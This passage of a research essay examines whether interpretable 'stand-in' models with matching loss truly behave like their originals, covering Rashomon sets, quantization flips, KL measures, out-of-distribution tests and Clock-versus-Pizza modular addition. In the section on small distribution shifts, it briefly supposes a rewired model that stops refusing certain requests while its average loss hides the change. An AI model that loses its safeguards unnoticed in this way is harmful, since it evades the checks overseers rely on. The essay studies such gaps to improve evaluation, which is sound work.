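*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the Rashomon set this way, around a baseline model, while other researchers measure from the best model in the class. To cover a stand-in and its original, the class has to include both architectures. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, which presents four conflicting accounts of a murder. The statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models in 2001. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) recounts that Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

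When members of the set give different answers to individual inputs, researchers speak of predictive multiplicity. Hsu and Calmon set out two measures of it that Marx and colleagues had introduced in 2020. With h(x) as the class that model h predicts for input x, and 1[·] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

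discrepancy = max over h in R of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set gives a different answer from the original. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single model does. If the set has three models and each differs from the original on a separate tenth of the inputs, ambiguity is 30 percent and discrepancy is 10 percent. Discrepancy is the relevant measure for someone using a single stand-in, because it is the largest share of inputs on which that stand-in can differ from the original.

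Both measures count a switch from 49 to 51 percent confidence as a full disagreement. Hsu and Calmon therefore proposed a third, Rashomon capacity, which uses the probabilities themselves:

capacity(x) = 2^C(x), where C(x) = max over w, min over q, of Σ_h w(h) KL(h(x) ‖ q)

The weights w over the models in the set sum to one, q is a central prediction chosen to be as close as possible to the weighted models, and the logarithms are to base 2. Capacity is 1 if all the models make the same prediction and rises to the number of classes if, for each class, some model gives it a probability of 1. Two models that give a class probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have a capacity of 1.0002, although they predict different classes. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the capacity is about 1.45.

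No one can list every neural network with a given loss, so researchers sample. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random choices. They then measured ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two near-best networks disagreed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the networks' accuracies were close to 86 percent, but ambiguity reached about 50 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, it mostly stayed below 20 percent. Two networks at 86 percent accuracy can disagree on at most 28 percent of inputs, since each is wrong on 14 percent, so the 50 percent reflects the size of the pool as well as how much its networks vary.

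The same experiments give some support to building a stand-in from the original's weights. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights disagreed more than networks with the same starting weights that differed only in the order of the data or the random choice of neurons to switch off during training. This held even though different starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance, so the size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its networks disagree. The contrast was weaker on images, and Im and colleagues found 8 percent disagreement despite shared starting weights.

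*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out that any sample of networks understates the variety of the full set, because the networks outside the sample can only add disagreements. This matters particularly for rewired models, since ordinary retraining would almost never produce a transformer with 0.2 percent of its attention edges. The disagreement among ordinary retrained networks may therefore be a poor guide to how far such a model is from its original.

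For language models, the closest evidence comes from *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), which measured the KL divergence between training runs of Pythia, a family of open models trained at several sizes with multiple random seeds per size. The loss fell throughout training, but the runs did not steadily become more alike. They did until about step 256, because every run was learning how common each token is while ignoring the context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, each run began to use context in its own way, and the runs moved sharply apart. After that, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, while runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

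Models can therefore be similar while their predictions are poor and become less similar as they improve. Fehlauer and colleagues tested models of 14 to 410 million parameters on fewer than 5,000 tokens, so the later convergence may go further at larger scales. Runs agreed most on common tokens and function words such as "the", and least on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less at the end of training than at the start.

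Some recent work tries to remove these disagreements. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) take pairs of models that disagree on some group of inputs, use held-out labels to find which does worse there, and correct that model. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) combine several fine-tuned models and send unstable cases to a human expert. Both approaches suit a bank that wants consistent loan decisions, but they don't help with a stand-in, which has to match the original model, including its mistakes.

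### Answers that change when a model is compressed

Compression, like rewiring, alters a finished model in the hope that nothing important changes. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but as many as 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which kept 8-bit weights and full-precision activations, caused almost no flips. When the team removed a model's last layers one by one, accuracy on a broad knowledge test held steady at first, while flips rose almost linearly.

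Dutta and colleagues explain why damage to a model can repair about as many answers as it spoils. The margin between a model's first and second choices is smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In a 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5 percent of the right answers on the knowledge test changed, compared with 13 percent of the wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has at least a fair chance of becoming right. A moderate disturbance should therefore leave accuracy stable, so stable accuracy is weak evidence that the model was not disturbed.

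The flip counts are also conservative because they omit changes from one wrong answer to another. Those changes should count when judging a stand-in, and including them would raise the count on the knowledge test by 43 percent.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models with added noise all kept their baseline accuracy as long as their KL divergence from the original stayed below 0.01. However, unchanged accuracy does not imply a small divergence.

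Divergence and flips still measure only how much has changed. Felicio compared two ways of pruning the same 4-billion-parameter model. On a set of school mathematics problems, both produced a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate. Yet one pruned model lost 33 points of accuracy and the other gained almost 5, evidently because which tokens changed mattered far more than how many.

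### An argument that cuts both ways

Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on their being accurate enough. Research on the Rashomon set, the set of near-optimal models for a problem, gives a reason to expect that they will be. According to Apicella and colleagues' summary, Semenova, Rudin and Parr showed in 2022 that when this set is large, some of the models in it are likely to be simple. Follow-up work found that noise in the data tends to enlarge the set. Next-token prediction is very noisy in this sense, since most contexts have many reasonable continuations. If the result carries over to transformers, which no one has shown, it would help explain why a GPT-2 with hardly any attention edges can predict so well.

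If the set of models with the same average loss is so large that it almost certainly contains an interpretable one, that is good news for someone who wants to deploy such a model. But it weakens the evidence that the interpretable model can stand in for the original, because researchers would have found one whether or not the original worked the same way.

Suppose a researcher gives a 30 percent chance to the hypothesis that the original closes brackets with a simple four-component circuit, and that if the hypothesis is true, a sparse model with that circuit and the same loss exists with probability 0.99. If the Rashomon set is large, such a model would probably exist even if the hypothesis is false, say with probability 0.9. Finding one should then raise the researcher's estimate only from 30 to 32 percent. If the set were small and that second probability were only 0.1, finding one should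 raise the estimate to 81 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation uses only the fact that the sparse model exists. The model would be stronger evidence if it had reached the four-component circuit after brief fine-tuning that kept its outputs close to the original's throughout, but the matching loss would add almost nothing to that evidence.

Better original models may reduce the problem for outputs. As the excess loss shrinks towards zero, the bound forces every model in the set towards the same predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues also saw larger models converge faster.

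### Comparing the outputs directly

Anyone who can measure both losses can also save the losses token by token, at almost no extra cost. For each token xₜ in the test text, let

δₜ = log p(xₜ | context) − log q(xₜ | context)

The average of δₜ is the ordinary loss gap. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the two values of δₜ are +0.81 and −0.81, so their average is zero but their average absolute value is 0.81. Reporting the spread of δₜ shows the differences that cancel out in the average.

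Because these differences leave out every token that the text did not use, researchers should also report the KL divergence at each position. The usual direction, KL(p ‖ q) with p from the original, weights each token by the original's probability. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) notes that it therefore penalises a copy most where the original places its probability. It penalises new behaviour less. If the original gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the rewired model gives it 0.1, with all other probabilities reduced in proportion, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.10 nats but KL(q ‖ p) is 0.37. It seems worth reporting both, since a stand-in that does things the original never does could mislead people as badly as one that lacks some of the original's behaviour.

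Rounding errors can also distort small divergences. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard KL function in PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train neural networks. On one nearly lossless 8-bit model, the function understated the average KL by 19 percent and returned impossible negative values for 30 percent of tokens. With one common setting it returned exactly zero, which a researcher could wrongly report as perfect agreement. Computing the divergence from the models' raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, was far more stable.

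The agreement rate, which is the share of positions where the two models rank the same token first, is easier to interpret. Felicio found that, across compressed models, the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL was less reliable for comparing compressed models measured on different originals and texts. In 11 percent of such pairs, the model with the lower KL had changed more top tokens, whereas the model with the lower total variation had done so in only 1 percent.

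Felicio also proves a bound that doesn't depend on how the changes arose. If the top token changes at some position, the total variation there is at least half the original's margin between its first and second choices. It follows that, for any threshold h,

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 TV / h

where F(h) is the share of positions at which the original's margin is below h, and TV is the average. If the average total variation is 0.02 and a tenth of positions have margins under 0.2, at most 30 percent of top tokens can differ. Compressed models typically came to about a sixth of their bound. Two models with an excess loss of 0.02 nats each might have a total variation of 0.2, and at h = 0.8 the bound would then permit changes at half of all positions, plus every position with a margin below 0.8. A loss match therefore guarantees very little about decisions, even between two excellent models.

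Averaging any of these measures can hide a rare failure, so researchers should also look at the tail. The 99th percentile of per-token KL won't reveal a behaviour that occurs on one token in a thousand, and the 99.9th barely will. For anything rarer, it is better to collect prompts that provoke the behaviour and report the results on them separately. Fehlauer and colleagues found that retrained models disagree most on rare tokens, which suggests also splitting the test text by token frequency.

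A natural baseline for judging the size of a divergence is the original model retrained with another seed. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated divergences between language models in bits per byte of text. Pythia models with 410 million parameters and different seeds were about 0.12 apart. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned descendant, and 2.2 between models picked at random. Fine-tuned models in public use have mostly been trained for new tasks, such as chatting, so their divergence probably overstates what careful rewiring would cause. Still, it shows that a model that starts from the original's weights can end up further from the original than a fresh training run would.

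The absolute values need caution because Kishino and colleagues inferred the divergence from how much two models' scores for whole passages varied, without comparing full distributions token by token. Their median for 4-bit quantization was 0.49 bits per byte, or about 1.4 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. Felicio measured 4-bit models directly and found a median of 0.11 nats per token. The models and quantization methods differed, but a gap of more than tenfold suggests that the two scales are not interchangeable. A researcher should measure the baseline and the stand-in with the same method on the same text.

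Most people can't afford to retrain a large original, but they can try the comparison on a smaller family such as Pythia, which already includes models trained with extra seeds. Or they can fine-tune the original twice without rewiring, using a different data order each time. Fine-tuning gives a stricter baseline because both copies start from the same weights. If the rewired model's outputs differ from the original's much more than the copies' outputs do, the rewiring itself has changed them, even if the average loss is the same.

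## Testing the stand-in on unfamiliar inputs

Comparing two models' outputs token by token shows how closely they agree on the text compared. They may agree because they follow the same rule, or because different rules happen to give the same answers on that text. To find out which, researchers need inputs on which the rules would give different answers. Such inputs are usually *out of distribution*, meaning they differ systematically from those used to train or compare the models.

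### Inputs that separate two rules

Suppose a network has to decide whether a string of round brackets is properly balanced. It could simply count, and answer yes if there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Or it could check the nesting, which also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are

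counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Counting | Nesting |
|---|---|---|
| (()()) | yes | yes |
| (())) | no | no |
|)( | yes | no |

Only strings like `)(`, which have equal counts but bad nesting, can show which rule a network follows. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, left all such strings out of the training data. Half of their 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. They trained 270 small transformers on these strings, varying the number of layers and heads, the penalty on large weights and the random seeds. Every network was right on at least 99 percent of new strings of those two kinds. The team then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting.

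On those strings, 66 networks answered yes every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered no at least 90 percent of the time, as the nesting rule requires. Most of the others fell in between. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could move a network's score by more than 90 percentage points. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two layers usually followed it more often than the counting rule. Rewiring a model may therefore change which rule it tends to learn, even if it can reach the same loss.

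On the test strings, eighteen of the one-layer networks answered yes if the first symbol was an opening bracket and no otherwise. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets about a quarter of them wrong. The team hypothesizes that a circuit left over from early training still affects the answer on unfamiliar strings, although the finished network suppresses it on familiar ones. If so, two models that disagree on unfamiliar inputs may still work the same way on familiar ones. Even then, the disagreement shows that findings from the stand-in can't be extended to the original on the unfamiliar inputs.

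*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a model with good test scores may fail in use. Sometimes a misleading cue in the training data improves predictions, such as the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles, and every well-trained model learns to use it. In other cases the training procedure is *underspecified*, meaning that it can produce many models with equally good scores and nothing in the data determines which one results. Both problems are bad for a product, but a stand-in should rely on the ink if the original does. Stress tests, too, should therefore score the stand-in's answers against the original's.

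D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that could all be adapted for the sparse-attention GPT-2. A stratified test splits ordinary data into groups and scores each separately, for example by how far back the model has to look for the information it needs. A shifted test changes the whole dataset in some chosen way. Passages of more than 64 tokens would be an obvious choice, since the sparse model never saw any during its extra training. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and compares the outputs. If "Mary gave a ball to" becomes "John gave a ball to", both models should switch their answer from John to Mary. Contrastive tests seem the most useful for identifying a rule, because only one thing changes.

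### Equal scores and different rules in language models

The best-known evidence from language models comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on a dataset called MNLI, in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. Accuracy was between 83.6 and 84.8 percent in every run, and two runs gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of examples on average.

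The team then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts that work on MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Across the runs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on swaps like this, and from 4 to 76 percent on pairs with an extra phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists". But no run scored above 4 percent on passive sentences. If the test had contained only passives, the 100 models would have looked nearly identical, so one unfamiliar test set is not enough.

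Those runs started from the same weights, as a rewired model and its original do when the builder uses fine-tuning. Even so, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the runs that handled word overlap well and the runs that failed lay in separate basins of the loss. This means that the loss rises between the two groups' weights.

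D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on MNLI. The rank correlation between a model's MNLI score and its HANS score was 0.07, so performance on familiar data barely predicted performance on the unfamiliar test. The correlation with MNLI was higher, about 0.4, for a test that added spelling errors. Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly related to one another, so a stand-in that matches its original on one test could still differ on another.

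The same team found this in image classifiers by training 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two networks disagreed on 25 percent of ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, and on 51 percent of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

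Training the models further on the same inputs can also expose a hidden difference. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to fill in missing words in text from an artificial grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. A model trained normally reached 3.204, and one trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks reached 3.206. The team then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations to recover part of the grammatical structure. Its accuracy was 89.9 percent for the normal model and 83.1 percent for the other.

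Both models were so close to the minimum loss that, by the bound in the previous section, their predictions could differ on average by at most 0.13 in total variation. So they probably differed mostly in how they represented the sentences. In a more extreme case, a lookup table gives the exact probabilities and so has the minimum loss, but a classifier trained on those probabilities reached only 71.2 percent. A stand-in with almost the same outputs as the original may therefore be a poor guide to how the original would respond to further training, such as safety training.

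Even without deliberate sabotage, larger models beat smaller ones with about the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the training text. The gap was smallest for the most realistic text, which came from another language model. Differences in loss are still informative. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven models that reached a lower loss, and all seven had higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. But ranking the models by loss did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

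More recent tests also suggest that the variation in McCoy and colleagues' hardest categories is not typical. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three random seeds and checked whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. It covered more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and configuration. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.02 and a mean of 0.061, but it was 0.16 or more in a tenth of the combinations.

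In the position paper *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw on several studies, including the one with 270 bracket networks, and write that random variation produces clusters of different behaviour when models are near the threshold for acquiring an ability. This may explain the uneven pattern, since models with the same loss may agree on abilities that are well established or entirely absent but differ on those near the threshold. If so, a researcher should concentrate the unfamiliar tests on tasks that the original only sometimes gets right.

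### Simplified copies of a bracket model

The experiments so far compared networks from separate training runs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a stand-in. They simplified part of a trained transformer with methods common in interpretability research, then checked whether the simplified copy still behaved like the original when the inputs changed.

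The task used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformer had two layers with one attention head each, and learned to predict the next symbol from 200,000 training strings. To choose the right closing bracket, it has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. In one known method, the first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer looks for the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After ( [ ] the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The latest opening bracket at depth 1 is round, so only a round closing bracket is allowed. Judging by plots of its internal values, the network seemed to use a version of this method.

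The team built several test sets of 20,000 strings each. The familiar set had new strings whose patterns of opening and closing had occurred in training with other bracket types. Other sets had new patterns, and one had deeper nesting. The team scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets. The original model was perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new patterns and correct about 75 percent of the time on deeper nesting.

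All the simplifications changed attention in the second layer. Two of them used keys and queries from a sample of 1,000 training strings. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which these vectors vary most, and the simplified copy keeps only the first few. Clustering sorts the sampled vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group. One-hot attention needs no sample and gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

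With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the SVD copy still made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often made different predictions, even though the original was still almost always right. Clustering also produced a copy that matched the original less well on new patterns than on familiar ones. Someone who tested only familiar patterns could have concluded that four dimensions hold everything this attention head uses.

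The plots suggest that the simplified copies lacked weaker directions that the original used to tell similar depths apart. SVD keeps the directions with the most variation, and these show roughly how deep a position is and whether its depth is odd or even. Familiar strings had at most 30 symbols, so this was presumably enough to pick out the right bracket. On new patterns, the copies tended to attend too far back, missing the right position by a multiple of two. Even with eight dimensions, the copy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

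One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It closely matched the original on familiar and new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting. In some of those cases, the original gave the most weight to the right bracket but still answered wrongly because it gave too much weight to others. Removing that extra weight corrected the answer.

This is a particular concern for sparse attention, which also removes weak connections. A sparse GPT-2 might be more reliable than the original on inputs where the original's attention spreads too widely. A researcher who tested only the sparse model would then miss a weakness in the original. The one-hot copy passed the tests on new patterns but later diverged on depth, so success on one kind of unfamiliar input did not carry over to another.

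Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on computer code. They trained transformers with four layers of four heads to predict the next character in Java functions, with brackets nested up to three deep. The unfamiliar inputs were more deeply nested Java functions and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The team simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original where the original was right.

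Agreement was consistently lower on the other languages than on familiar Java. More deeply nested Java showed no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap on other languages was small for spaces and keywords but larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions cut agreement on repeated names to 75 percent on Java and as low as 61 percent on an unseen language. That head seems to be part of an induction circuit, the copying mechanism described earlier.

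Bracket matching and copying need precise attention to one place in the text. They are also popular subjects for circuit research, so a stand-in may be least reliable on the tasks where researchers most want one. Circuits pruned from a larger model can also generalise wrongly.

The team used very small models and changed only one part at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might close some of the gap. Their copies also had no further training, whereas a rewired model usually has a lot. Further training can repair damage on the training text, but the loss doesn't reward repairing it elsewhere. Such training could therefore widen the gap by improving agreement only on familiar inputs.

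### How a small shift exposes a hidden error

A short theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) explains why a loss match can fail so quickly when the inputs change. Li treats an explanation as a simpler model that makes its own predictions, but the proof works equally well for a rewired model and its original.

For each example, let g be the stand-in's loss minus the original's. Suppose the two average losses on the familiar distribution P are within ε₀ of each other. Suppose also that there is some region A, perhaps a very rare one, where the stand-in's loss is higher by at least r on average. Now make a new distribution by drawing a share λ of the examples from A and the rest from P. The average gap on the new distribution is

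(1 − λ) × (average g on P) + λ × (average g in A) ≥ λr − ε₀

The bound follows because the average of g on P is at least −ε₀. In the earlier example, a rewired model stopped refusing certain requests. Its loss rose by 20 nats on each token that opens a refusal, but small reductions elsewhere kept its average loss equal to the original's. If λ is 0.05, about one token in twenty now opens a refusal, and the gap in average loss grows from zero to 1 nat.

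The shift is modest in that the total variation between the old and new distributions is at most λ. The paper also describes the true model as robust to the shift, but the theorem supports this only weakly. If no single loss can exceed B, the theorem limits the change in the true model's loss to λB, which is at least as large as the error λr that the shift exposes, since r cannot exceed B. The true model may therefore also get much worse on the new inputs, and the theorem guarantees only that the gap between the models grows.

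It also assumes that the region exists and gives no method for finding it. Because it compares losses, it misses regions where the stand-in does better than the original, as the one-hot copy did on deep nesting. Counting disagreements catches those regions too. If the two models give different answers on a share a of the inputs in A, they differ on at least λa of the new mixture, whichever is right.

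To find inputs where the stand-in differs from the original, researchers can group the token-by-token losses from the ordinary comparison by token type and look for groups with an unusually large gap between the two models. Anyone who has both sets of weights can also search directly for inputs that make the models' predictions diverge. That seems a better use of effort than running more standard benchmarks, which may not contain the inputs where the stand-in fails.

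### Predicting behaviour from the inside

Nobody can test every kind of unfamiliar input, so it would help to be able to predict which rule a model will follow on them from its internals on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues tried this with their bracket networks by looking for attention heads that, on familiar strings, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings, and 68 percent of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

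They also measured how well the heads could rank networks held out of the analysis. Given one network that followed the nesting rule and one that didn't, the head test ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent using the training settings alone. When the held-out networks had a combination of layers and weight penalty that the predictor had not seen, accuracy fell to 73 percent using the heads and to 54 percent, close to guessing, using the settings. This second comparison is more relevant to a stand-in because rewiring changes the settings.

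A second experiment used 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" One that moves the main auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main one, and every model scored perfectly on new sentences of that kind. Of the models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76 percent moved the correct verb in most of the unfamiliar sentences. Of the models that moved the correct verb in most of those sentences, 85 percent had such a head.

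Ablation did not support the idea that these heads carry out the rule. When the team flattened the heads' attention in the question models, behaviour hardly changed. In the bracket networks, some of the predictive heads worked against the nesting rule, and networks with those heads followed the rule more closely when attention was flattened. The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation that does no harm on familiar text is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and researchers should repeat it on unfamiliar inputs in both the stand-in and the original.

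### When no input can separate two methods

Even a perfect set of tests would miss some differences in how two machines compute their answers. One machine might multiply 14 by 23 by splitting 23 into 20 and 3, which gives 280 + 42 = 322. Another might double 14 repeatedly to get 28, 56, 112 and 224. Since 23 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 16, it would then add 14 + 28 + 56 + 224, which also gives 322. Both methods are correct for every pair of whole numbers, so their answers will match on any input, however unfamiliar.

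As with the two sorting programs, someone would see the difference only by looking at or changing the intermediate values. Trained networks can also differ in this way. For example, small transformers can learn the "Clock" or "Pizza" method for modular addition.

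## Whether networks of equal loss share an algorithm

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Small networks learn it perfectly, and researchers can check every possible input, so it has become a standard test of whether equally good networks compute the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add with 59 numbers instead of 12 and concluded that the networks used at least two different methods.

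### Two ways to add on a clock face

Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. If there are p numbers, the number a goes to the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

where k is a whole number that emerges during training. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour is 30° further round.

The Clock method adds the two angles. For 10 + 5, 300° + 150° = 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, the position of 3. A network has to multiply coordinates to do this, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can do the multiplication because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input.

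The Pizza method averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then doubles that point's angle. The average for 10 + 5 lies at 225°, which doubles to 450°, equivalent to 90°, so the answer is 3. The average for 1 + 2 lies at 45°, which doubles to 90°, so the answer is also 3. The two averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. The method needs no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and an MLP can easily compute absolute values.

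For each candidate answer c, the two methods give the scores

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the average from the centre.

| Sum | Answer | Direction of the average | Clock score for the answer | Pizza score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 45° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 | 3 | 225° | 1 | 0.26 |
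| 1 + 7 | 8 | none (at the centre) | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on a circle, because every such pair averages to the centre whatever its sum. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with a different k, so a pair far apart on one circle can be close together on another.

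### How the team told the methods apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail. Model A had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, and Model B had ordinary attention. They first nudged the embedding of each input number and compared the effects on the output. In the Pizza method, the two numbers matter only through their average, so nudging either has the same effect, whereas in the Clock method the effect of nudging one number depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects, which they called gradient symmetricity, was 99 percent in Model A and 33 percent in Model B.

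The second test asked how much the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs:

distance irrelevance = (average spread of scores among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread of scores among all pairs)

The spread is the standard deviation. A value near 0 means that distance largely determines the score, as in the Pizza method. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. When the team kept only one of Model A's circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. They confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the MLP's outputs for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the MLP as a black box, so it shows what the step does but not how the MLP computes it.

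To find out what decides between the methods, the team blended the two kinds of attention. If M is a head's ordinary attention matrix and J is a matrix of ones, the blend is

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

As the attention rate α rose from 0 to 1, the trained networks switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. The switch came at a higher α in wider networks. "The Clock and the Pizza" attributes this to extra width improving the linear layers more than attention. All the networks compared were perfectly accurate on held-out sums.

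This result is uncomfortable for anyone who rewires attention, because α is itself a restriction on attention. Restricting attention left accuracy perfect but changed the algorithm, at least by these two measures. However, the networks were trained from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether gradually restricting attention in a trained Clock network would turn it into a Pizza network.

The two methods aren't the only possibilities either. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles. The team left the other networks mostly unexplained.

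### Whether the two methods are really one

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the division between Clock and Pizza networks. The inputs to the first MLP layer should lie on a circle in a Clock network, because attention has already added the angles, and fill a disc in a Pizza network. The team found nearly identical discs in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with constant attention were also almost indistinguishable on the team's measures from those with ordinary attention. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

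They also prove a theorem that explains the disc. It assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If the two phases φ and ψ are always equal, the inputs to the whole group of neurons reduce to the sum of the two circle points, which is the Pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The theorem's assumptions exclude a Clock, so it rules one out in a real network only if the neurons meet those assumptions. The case against the Clock therefore depends on the measurements, which seem strong for the first layer.

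*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) unifies the methods at a more abstract level, using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose the answer is a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. Each clue leaves many candidates, but only 10 satisfies both. In the team's account, each circle in a network gives an approximate clue of this kind, and the final layer combines them. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p. The team compares the differences between networks to those between two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

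This is a reasonable use of "same algorithm", but it may be too abstract for a stand-in. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in each network's embeddings, Model B still got every sum right, while Model A's accuracy fell to 91 percent. With a single circle, Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at particular distances between the inputs, while Model B's did not depend on distance. A researcher who had studied only Model B would have predicted the wrong result for Model A, whether or not both were approximating the same theorem. If a stand-in is meant to predict how interventions affect the original, the description they share has to be detailed enough to support those predictions.

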